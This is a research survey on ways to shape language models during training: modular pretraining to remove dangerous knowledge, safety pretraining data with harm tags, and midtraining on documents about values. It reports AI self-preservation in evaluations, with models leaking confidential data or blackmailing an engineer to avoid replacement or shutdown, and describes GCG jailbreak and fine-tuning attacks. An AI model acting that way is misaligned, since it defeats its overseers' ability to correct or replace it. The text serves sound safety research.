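Nobody has yet published a test of concept anchoring in a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Other researchers have imposed different kinds of structure on transformers, and the BERT experiment by Chen and colleagues is the closest to anchoring because it also uses a penalty on an internal property. Their loss is

L + λ · (sum of γ over all grammatically connected pairs of words)

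where L is BERT's ordinary loss and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ suppresses attention between grammatical neighbours, and a negative λ rewards it.

Suppressing this attention for only the first 3,000 steps gave a small advantage that had disappeared by step 300,000, when the loss was 1.55 with or without the early suppression. Models trained with and without it still differed in their predictions by more than two ordinary models with different random seeds usually do. Their internal representations, measured with CKA, had become about as similar as those of two ordinary models.

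Rewarding the attention structure throughout training sped up learning at first, but after 100,000 steps the loss was 2.39, compared with 1.77 for normal training. The model was no better at judging grammar, and after fine-tuning it scored 59 percent on language-understanding tasks, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary model. The structure was useful when it developed by itself, but forcing more of it on the model limited the other strategies it could use.

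Chen and colleagues switched off the suppression at many different steps, but they kept the reward on throughout training. They also fine-tuned all the models, but they measured task scores and not whether the attention pattern survived. They did not report the run most relevant to imposed structure, in which the reward stops partway through and training continues.

### Weight-sparse transformers

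In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every optimizer step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually raised the share of zeros until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

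To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest set of internal components, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same loss. The one for closing strings had 12 components and 9 connections. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models.

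Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient. The researchers kept the constraint on until the end of training and studied the finished models, so their results don't cover what happens to the circuits if training continues without the constraint or if a developer fine-tunes the model.

### Gradient routing and removable modules

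Developers can also control which part of a network learns something, without specifying how that part represents it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. The mask is usually 1 for the part of the network that should learn from that example and 0 for the rest.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied this to knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. The work came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a transformer. A layer's output is then

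h_out = core(h_in) + the sum of mᵢ · moduleᵢ(h_in)

where each mᵢ is 1 if module i is switched on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help predict the text. The module always learns from it, but in the main experiment the core learned from only half of the batches of virology text. On general text the core always learns, and one time in five a random module is also switched on so that the core learns to work with and without modules. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and serve the rest of the model.

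The standard of comparison is data filtering, which means training a separate model without the sensitive texts. Roland and colleagues express performance as a fraction of an ordinary model's training, so a score of 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts texts on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60 percent of its run. In a test with children's stories, topics whose module was on scored 0.95 on average, against 0.96 with filtering. In one setup, a topic whose module was off scored 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering.

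The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After deleting a module, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens from the deleted subject. The model resisted relearning about as well as a filtered model did. A model that had learned everything, and then had the knowledge trained out of it, recovered most of what it had lost. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack than this small one would partly succeed even against filtered models.

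Resistance appeared to grow with model size, up to 5 billion weights, partly because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. Roland and colleagues also note that the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects, in absolute terms, than the smaller ones.

Roland and colleagues also lifted the constraint on half of the training data by removing its labels and letting every part of the network learn from it. With the modules deleted, the model scored 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which couldn't remove sensitive texts that had no label. A likely explanation is what *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on such methods, calls absorption. Once a module has specialized in virology, it is already active in predicting virology texts, so it takes up most of what the network learns from new ones, even with no mask to direct the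 gradients. If that is right, the separation partly maintains itself. However, the labelled half kept reinforcing the separation throughout training, and Roland and colleagues have not confirmed the mechanism.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Later training can outbid a penalty. Suppose the anchor term has strength λ, and a new task lowers its own loss by g for every radian that a concept turns away from its anchor. At an angle θ, the anchor pulls back with a force of λ · sin θ, so the concept settles where

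sin θ = g / λ

With λ = 1 and g = 0.1, the concept turns by about 6 degrees, and with g = 0.5 it turns by 30 degrees. If g exceeds 1, the anchor can't hold the concept, because the anchor's pull is never stronger than λ. Once the developer switches the anchor off, even a very small g will turn the concept if training goes on long enough.

Optimization can't override a hard constraint. Dividing z by its length puts it on the unit sphere whatever the weights are, and the network can't use a module that the developer has deleted. But some hard constraints hold only while the developer keeps applying them. In the weight-sparse transformers, for example, the optimizer still computes gradients for the weights at zero. If a developer fine-tuned such a model without resetting those weights to zero, most of them would move away from zero at the first step.

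Each of these changes would be tiny, but there would be about a thousand times as many of them as surviving weights. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. If one weight of size 1 survives and 999 are at zero, a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 could bring each of the 999 to 0.01. If their effects all added up, they would be ten times as large as the original weight's effect, although in practice many would cancel. The developer could prevent this growth by allowing only the nonzero weights to change.

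A hard constraint also protects only what it specifies. Normalization keeps every colour on the sphere, but the whole arrangement can still rotate. A fixed pattern of connections doesn't determine what the connections carry. Deleting a module removes its weights, but the core can relearn the subject from new data. And Anthropic points out that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can put it in a separate module.

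The same limit applies to a modular model that developers want to turn into an assistant. The fine-tuning attacks began after the module was deleted, so they test how hard it is to restore the knowledge, but not whether the knowledge stays in its module when developers train the complete model on dialogues, with all modules on and no masks. During that training, the core could learn some virology from the module's answers, and deleting the module afterwards would remove less of that knowledge. Absorption might prevent this. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would strengthen the separation or erode it, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

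## Introducing safety data at different points of pretraining

Anchors and masks act on a network's internals. Developers can also leave the training procedure alone and change the text the model is trained on. They have to decide whether to start from the first token or at some later point.

### Changing the text

In an early attempt, Korbak, Shi and colleagues scored pretraining text by how well it matched human preferences and trained models to predict the text given its score (*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, 2023). In models with about 100 million weights, this produced less toxic output than fine-tuning did.

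Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a fuller method in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored each web document for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, using the higher of the scores from a language model and a smaller classifier. They then changed the text in four ways.

- Filtering keeps only the documents with a score of 0.
- Rewriting applies to scores 1 to 3. A language model rewrites each document so that it keeps the facts but explains what is harmful about them. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
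- Refusals replace documents with scores of 4 or 5. Each becomes a dialogue in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. Maini and colleagues also turned these dialogues into essays, which they call moral education.
- Tagging inserts a special marker at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5 percent of their length, and never in safe ones.

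The tags can also guide the model's writing. A method called SafeBeam develops several partial answers in parallel. At each step, it computes the probability that the harm tag would come next after each one, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and continues with the most likely of the remaining answers. If four partial answers have tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, SafeBeam discards the first two, however fluent they are. SafeBeam uses only the ranking of these probabilities, so it discards half of the candidates even when all of them are harmless.

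In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues insert, at regular intervals, short reflections on the safety of the preceding text, because a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful.

### What each change contributed

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the pretraining text, then gave them all instruction tuning that included refusals. Every model then refused nearly all harmful requests. The models differed much only after they were fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This fine-tuning weakens refusals even though the problems contain nothing harmful.

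| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Full recipe, including tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The other changes all made the model safer. The versions without tags averaged between 42.7 and 43.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 42.8 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text.

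They also tested adding the tags only during instruction tuning. After the mathematics stage, attacks on that model succeeded about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for the model that had seen tags in pretraining. However, the model with late tags seems to have had standard pretraining, without the rewritten documents and refusals. Those changes alone had lowered the rate to 20 percent, so the timing of the tags can't explain the whole difference. The model with early tags also saw far more tagged text.

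### Starting at once, later or never

The experiments above changed the pretraining text from the first token. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The models trained only on safe documents until the interventions began, after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens. In a fourth case, the interventions never began, which is the same as filtering throughout. One set of models received all the interventions, and another received rewriting and refusals but no tags.

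Sam and colleagues tested every model at three stages. They had the base models complete the beginnings of harmful texts. After instruction tuning, they tested the models on harmful requests from four standard collections, and they repeated this test after training the models on GSM8K for one epoch. The table shows which starting points for safety data gave the lowest attack success rates.

| Stage | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
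|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics | about 20% (text), 0% or 20% (caption) | 0% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model that never received the interventions was the least safe, in line with the earlier result on filtering.

Sam and colleagues are inconsistent about when to start. In the results section, they put the best start for ordinary sampling at roughly 20 percent of the way through pretraining. They favour 0 or 20 percent in the conclusion and the caption of the matching graph, and recommend 20 to 60 percent in the abstract. Only 20 percent fits all of these. They also present attack rates only as graphs, and the error ranges for ordinary sampling cover repeated sampling from the same model, not repeated pretraining, so small differences between neighbouring starting points mean little.

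Sam and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model begins its answer with "Sure". With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted this attack significantly better than the other two, including the one that started immediately. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

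Starting early did not obviously reduce ability. The average benchmark score was 37.2 percent for a start at 0, 36.7 percent at 20, 35.6 percent at 60, and 36.1 percent with no interventions. Much of the difference came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the scores were 12.7, 10.0, 5.8 and 6.0 percent, in the same order. Rewriting keeps facts that filtering removes, so a model trained on rewritten documents for longer may learn more of them. An early start slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests with ordinary sampling but slightly increased them with SafeBeam.

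### Separating safe from harmful text

Sam and colleagues trained linear probes to tell safe web documents from harmful ones using the model's last-layer activations. The earlier the interventions had started, the better the probes did. The effect of starting earlier was slight without tags and much larger with them.

Training with tags almost guarantees this result. A language model predicts the next token by applying an essentially linear function to its last layer's activations, so a model that has learned to expect the harm tag in harmful text must separate harmful from safe text along some direction in that layer. SafeBeam also uses the model's prediction of the tag. The two advantages of introducing safety data from the start, better probes and better results with SafeBeam, may therefore both come from having learned the tag well.

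Under ordinary sampling, the base models that got safety data starting 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining gave safer answers than the one that got it from the start, even though probes separated safe from harmful text less well in them.

### Start time or amount of data?

In this study, models that started the safety interventions earlier also trained on more safety data. The model that had them from the start trained with them for 600 billion tokens, and the others for 480, 240 and 0 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that start time and amount of safety data varied together, but argue that the effect was not monotonic, since models with fewer of these tokens were sometimes safer.

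This answer rules out the idea that more safety data is always better, but there could still be an ideal amount. If the best amount were between 240 and 480 billion tokens, regardless of when in the run they came, starts at 20 and 60 percent would still beat the others. The amount of data could also fully explain the probe results and most of the SafeBeam results, where starting at once was best. To separate the effect of amount from that of timing, researchers could give every model 240 billion tokens with the interventions, placed at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

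The interventions also continued until the end of pretraining in every run that used them. Golatkar and colleagues showed that early weight decay had a lasting effect by switching it off partway through training. Nobody has done the same with safety data, so there is no direct evidence that a model benefits from safety data used only in, say, the first fifth of pretraining.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, held the amount of data fixed, though they used texts about music instead of safety data. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on the music texts, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. They varied the share of music data they moved from the second stage into pretraining, from none to all of it. Every model read each music text exactly once.

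As Feng and colleagues moved more music data into pretraining, the model predicted music texts worse before the chemistry stage but better after it. Early exposure therefore improved retention even though the total amount of data was the same. The researchers conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes, which makes sense for a developer who cares about performance both before and after fine-tuning. But if retention keeps improving as more data moves into pretraining, a developer who cares only about retention should put all the data into pretraining.

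In another experiment, Feng and colleagues continued the music stage until the models stopped improving. Models with and without early exposure then predicted music about equally well, but those with more early exposure forgot less during the chemistry stage. Maini and colleagues' refusal results were similar, in that their models also looked alike until further fine-tuning. Testing an assistant just before release can miss such a difference.

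Feng and colleagues found the same advantage with instruction data instead of music, and in models with a billion parameters. *Mix Early, Forget Less* (2026) also reports that making relevant data a few percent of the pretraining mixture leads to less forgetting than adding it only after pretraining.

### Why early exposure might last

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network like the one Springer and colleagues used, in which a feature that starts at zero stays there. Suppose a feature occurs only in music texts, where it has strength β, and music makes up a fraction α of pretraining. Its effective strength in the mixture is then

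αβ

With β = 50 and α = 0.02, the effective strength is 1. If that exceeds the threshold for learning a feature during pretraining, the network learns a feature reserved for music. If pretraining contains no music, the effective strength is zero and the network does not learn this feature.

In the later stages, a network without a separate music feature can fit music texts only by changing features that it also uses for other text. Training on chemistry texts then changes those features again, and the network loses what it learned about music. A separate music feature receives no gradient from chemistry texts, so it doesn't change. In the one-weight model, the curvature in that feature's direction would be zero.

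The explanation depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that some features are exactly zero, but this is seldom true in a real network, so enough later training could still build new ones. The second is that the later data don't change the reserved features. Chemistry texts may not change features reserved for music, but data that train an assistant to comply more readily would probably change the features that produce refusals.

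The experiments also compare adding safety data during pretraining with adding it at a later stage. They are evidence for including some safety data before post-training starts, but because they don't compare the beginning of pretraining with its end, they don't show whether to start 0, 20 or 60 percent of the way through.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data also contains a great deal of text about AI systems, much of it describing systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on such text behaves like the systems it describes. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens.

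They wrote test questions that each offered two actions, one of them misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. In one question, the model designs its own successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. For each of 2,671 questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system chose the aligned action, and about as many in which it chose the misaligned one. The documents included news articles, lectures, research papers and film plots. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The documents made up about 1 percent of the training text in the two runs that used them.

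The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the effect carried over to questions without matching documents. Adding misaligned examples had no such effect on those questions. Random answers would score 50 percent, so the rates of 45 and 51 percent are hard to interpret. They could reflect a mixture of preferences, or a small model that often failed to understand the question.

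All the models then went through the same post-training, about four billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. Much of the advantage from aligned examples survived. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on unaltered text. Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned examples also did better than the one trained on unaltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

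In several settings, models that had read the aligned examples became slightly more misaligned during post-training. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the post-training safety data dealt with harmful requests from users, not with deception or power-seeking by the AI system. The examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Finally, choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task, which models of this size can't do.

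### Early and late documents

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only near the end of the base model's training. The original run contained about 5.5 billion tokens of them. One alternative used 500 million tokens, all in midtraining, which is the last 9 percent of that training. Another used 500 million tokens in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of replayed text.

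Before post-training, the late documents changed the models' answers more than documents spread throughout pretraining. After post-training, the model that had read aligned examples throughout had the lowest misalignment rate, 13.2 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for the model that read them in an extra stage at the end. The late examples lost more of their effect, much as Feng and colleagues found with music, but a gap of two percentage points between single training runs is weak evidence.

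The late approach also achieved nearly the same result after post-training with about an eleventh of the documents. The amount again varied with the timing, but here there were fewer late documents, so they were clearly more effective per token. Part of the reason may be the learning rate, which Tice and colleagues raised again at the start of midtraining. Misaligned examples added late also left models more misaligned after post-training, unlike the same kind of examples spread throughout training.

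These changes reduced general ability. After post-training, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 49 percent with unaltered text, 47 percent with either late approach, and 45 percent with aligned examples throughout.

### How long filtering lasts

Filtering weakened refusals in the experiments by Maini and colleagues, but developers also use it to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The first stage flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the stronger version, they removed all flagged documents, between 8 and 10 percent of the total. In the weaker version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the final stage of training and put many of them back. The filtering used less than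 1 percent of the compute needed for training.

They measured the models' knowledge with a multiple-choice test on biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing, so they removed questions that models could answer without reading them. The models trained on filtered data knew much less of this material than one trained on unfiltered data, with no apparent loss in other subjects.

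O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this training, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. But the text amounted to only about 0.06 percent of the tokens used to train the model, so an attacker with more data could teach the models more of it.

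Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered-out knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking can leave knowledge in the network that later training makes usable again. A filtered model has to learn that knowledge from new data, and Wikipedia articles on other subjects don't contain it.

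This also helps explain why filtering failed to strengthen refusals. Filtering can keep a model from learning a laboratory technique, but writing a threatening letter takes no special knowledge. The model has to learn to refuse such requests, and examples of harmful requests and good responses are useful for teaching this.

Models trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. Adding false information about the subject in the final stage of training gave no clear improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test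 scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them biology vocabulary.

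## Midtraining on documents about values and rules

Most developers who want to give a model certain values start from a pretrained base model. Midtraining lets them add documents about those values at a small fraction of the cost of a new pretraining run. They hope the documents will influence what the model learns from later fine-tuning, because a few thousand example answers are consistent with many different motives. An assistant that declines to falsify accounts may have learned to value honesty, or only to decline requests that mention accounts. The difference appears only in situations the examples don't cover.

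### From a page of rules to a training corpus

The developers first write a short statement of the values or rules, and language models then turn it into thousands of documents. For example, Baines and colleagues crossed 36 subject areas with 68 kinds of document, such as incident reports, textbook chapters and email threads. They assigned each planned document one part of the rules. Half of the planned documents worked through a concrete case, and the rest described the practice in general terms. A language model wrote a draft, criticized it and rewrote it, and another model checked that the result stated the rules correctly. About a fifth failed.

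The developers midtrain the base model on these documents mixed with ordinary text, often in equal amounts. They then teach the model to follow instructions and fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. The examples show the model how to act on the reasons given in the documents.

### Same examples, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same chats, in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy was trained on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies trained on the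 documents but not the chats shifted less.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models. They wanted to separate two effects, since documents about affordability may make a model favour cheap things whether or not it ever reads about cheese. If T is the strength of the value in the model's answers, the effect of the documents on what the model learns from the cheese chats is

[T(documents and chats) − T(chats only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

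Suppose the documents raise T from 40 to 55 percent without the chats and from 45 to 60 percent with them. The result is zero, because the documents add 15 points either way. If they instead raise T from 45 to 75 percent with the chats, they add 30 points rather than 15. The result is then 15 points, and the documents have changed the chats' effect on T.

Of the twelve results (six models, two values), six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest effect was 20 points, for affordability in Mistral Nemo, but the same model showed no effect for America. Llama showed an effect for America but none for affordability. Each result came from a single training run, so some of the inconsistency may be chance. The effect exists, but a developer can't rely on it appearing in a particular model.

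### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on safety-relevant behaviour. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. The documents discussed why fear of termination can distort judgement and why an AI system should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning examples were short chats without tools. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

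| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Example answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example answers | 5% | 7% |

The documents also cut the number of examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But the advantage can shrink when examples are plentiful. Qwen3 without the documents caught up when trained on up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning. Both versions then scored close to zero, so only a harder test could show whether a difference remained.

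The content of the documents also matters. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions and made models less likely to reinterpret a safety rule as permission for harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of reinterpretation fell from 20 percent with the bare rules to 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations.

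Baines and colleagues reproduced the main result, then replaced some of the example answers with ones that violated the values. Without these replacements, Qwen2.5 models midtrained on the documents acted harmfully 6 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for models that were not. When 2 percent of the answers violated the values, the rates were 31 and 65 percent. At 20 percent, the rate for the model midtrained on the documents returned to 67 percent, the same as before any alignment training. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80 percent of the answers violated the values.

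Li and colleagues had reported much flatter curves. But their curve for Qwen2.5 started at about 50 percent harmful actions with no opposing examples, and elsewhere they reported 5 percent for the same condition. Baines and colleagues retested the released model and measured 3 percent. A curve that starts near the untrained rate has little room to rise, so it can make a model look more resistant than it is.

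### Documents about Claude's constitution

Anthropic has used this approach on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about the constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AI systems that live up to it. After training on a large set of both, a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown 19 percent of the time, down from 65 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary conversations with difficult users.

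Kutasov and colleagues also rewrote the documents as question-and-answer chats. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, though the gap was small on open-ended questions. The researchers attribute this to models learning most facts from documents in pretraining and learning from chats mainly how to use those facts.

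Their fine-tuning experiments also suggest that training works better when it includes reasons. Training on about 10,000 scenarios in which an AI system passes up a chance to act unethically reduced misconduct in similar tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. In the most efficient dataset, which was quite unlike the test, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data reduced the rate to about 1 percent.

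To test whether the effect of the documents survives reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One received only general fine-tuning. The other three were trained on the constitution documents and then fine-tuned in different ways. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The benefit of the documents persisted, and the researchers conclude that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other.

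In this experiment, though, the rewards favoured the same values as the documents, and the version without documents also became better aligned during reinforcement learning. The result shows that documents can add something to later training that favours the same values. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

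### Reasoning training without safety training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test in which later training had no safety component. The researchers made three versions of a base model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They midtrained one on about 340 million tokens of the stories and articles by Tice and colleagues in which AI systems choose the aligned action, and another on a similar amount in which the systems choose the misaligned one, with no ordinary text mixed into either set. The third version skipped midtraining. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

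They measured alignment at increasing distance from the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents, the model that had read about aligned systems did best and the one that had read about misaligned systems did worst. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on questions drawn from a textbook.
- In chat tests, the two midtrained models mostly scored alike, and both scored at least as well as the model without midtraining. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about misaligned systems did better than the one that had read about aligned systems.
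- In tests where the model acts as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly. The model with aligned documents scored highest in two of these tests and lowest in another.

Scores on nearly all the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, although it included no safety training, and the rise was larger than the documents' effect. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misalignment of either kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, which would explain why both midtrained models sometimes beat the third. The researchers call the results preliminary. They tried only one kind of document, fictional scenarios, and 340 million tokens may have been too few.

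The two experiments used different documents, models and rewards, and neither shows which difference explains their different results. It is therefore too early to conclude that the effects of Anthropic's documents survive reinforcement learning and those of OpenAI's do not.

### The ship dispatchers

Baines and colleagues designed a task that let them vary these factors separately. An AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages in an invented world. A charter determines the right crew without mentioning cost. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage needs. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further criteria break ties. The competing motive is to choose the cheapest crew.

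One of the examples shows how both motives can lead to the same answer. A voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Only the Kest crew has a skill of at least 4, so the clerk must choose it under the charter. Kest charges a fee of 40 coins, 20 coins per sailor per day, and a supplement of 65, for a total of 405. The next cheapest crew, Uvara, would cost 510, so a clerk who chooses Kest may be following the charter or saving money. If Kest's fee were 400 coins instead of 40, it would cost 765, one and a half times as much as Uvara, and the choice would reveal the clerk's motive. In the tests, the charter's crew cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest.

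The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights. One copy trained on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter (47.5 million distinct tokens, each used four times), another on the same amount about clerks who maximize profit, and a third only on unrelated text. All three learned to follow instructions and then trained on 8,192 dispatch examples, except in the first row of the table. The table shows how often they chose the charter's crew when a different crew was cheapest.

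| Dispatch examples | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 16% | 19% |
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour profit, the rest ambiguous | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% favour the charter, the rest ambiguous | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined the outcome. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, 8 points more than the model trained without them. Its answers could still state the charter's rules and endorse them. Increasing the charter documents to a billion tokens raised the rate only to 17 percent.

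The 2 percent of examples that favoured profit supplied all the evidence about which motive was right. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a clerk follows the charter. An ambiguous example is equally likely under both motives, so even thousands of them leave the odds unchanged. If an example that favours profit is ten times as likely from a clerk who maximizes profit, one such example shifts the odds to 10 to 9 in favour of profit, and a second shifts them to 100 to 9. Neural networks don't update odds in this way, but gradient descent has a similar asymmetry. A model that follows the charter already predicts the ambiguous examples well, so only the other 164 push it to change its motive.

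This can't be the full explanation, because the documents lost most of their effect in another run where the evidence was balanced. In that run, 10 percent of the examples favoured the charter, 10 percent favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous, so the documents could have decided the outcome. Direct examples of the choice seem to have far more influence than text about it, even when the examples contradict each other.

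The opposing examples also made the model sensitive to price. After ambiguous fine-tuning, it kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew became more expensive. After fine-tuning with 2 percent profit examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose.

One combination of model and documents was less fragile than the others. After 164 examples favouring the charter, GLM-4.5-Air trained on the profit documents still chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on unrelated text.

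The fine-tuning used a peak learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the midtraining rate. One can't simply attribute the loss to the higher rate, because this fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) and left the midtrained weights unchanged. Baines and colleagues didn't vary the fine-tuning rate, so we don't know how much of the charter's influence a lower rate would have preserved.

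### Rules that fine-tuning never shows

Developers can't demonstrate every situation, so they would like documents to cover the rest. To test whether documents can do this, Baines and colleagues used documents that covered all seven of the charter's rules for choosing crews, but left two of the rules, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers, out of the dispatch examples. Every example favoured the charter, so nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the documents.

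The models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly whether or not they had been trained on documents about the charter. On the two rules omitted from the examples, the documents raised the success rate of GLM-4.5-Air from 19 to 53 percent and that of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 26 to 37 percent, much smaller gains than examples of those rules would have produced.

Even this gain came partly from demonstrations inside the documents. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the omitted rules with general descriptions of the same total length, the gain shrank in both models. For the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, they also removed the worked cases for all the rules. After ambiguous fine-tuning, that model followed the charter 37 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent with the worked cases and 22 percent without any charter documents, so about a third of the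 benefit came from description alone.

Baines and colleagues also wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which, for example, every line ends with two semicolons and the logical operators are in capitals. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used four of the language's rules and didn't need four others.

| Model | Omitted rules, before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
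|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion weights | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

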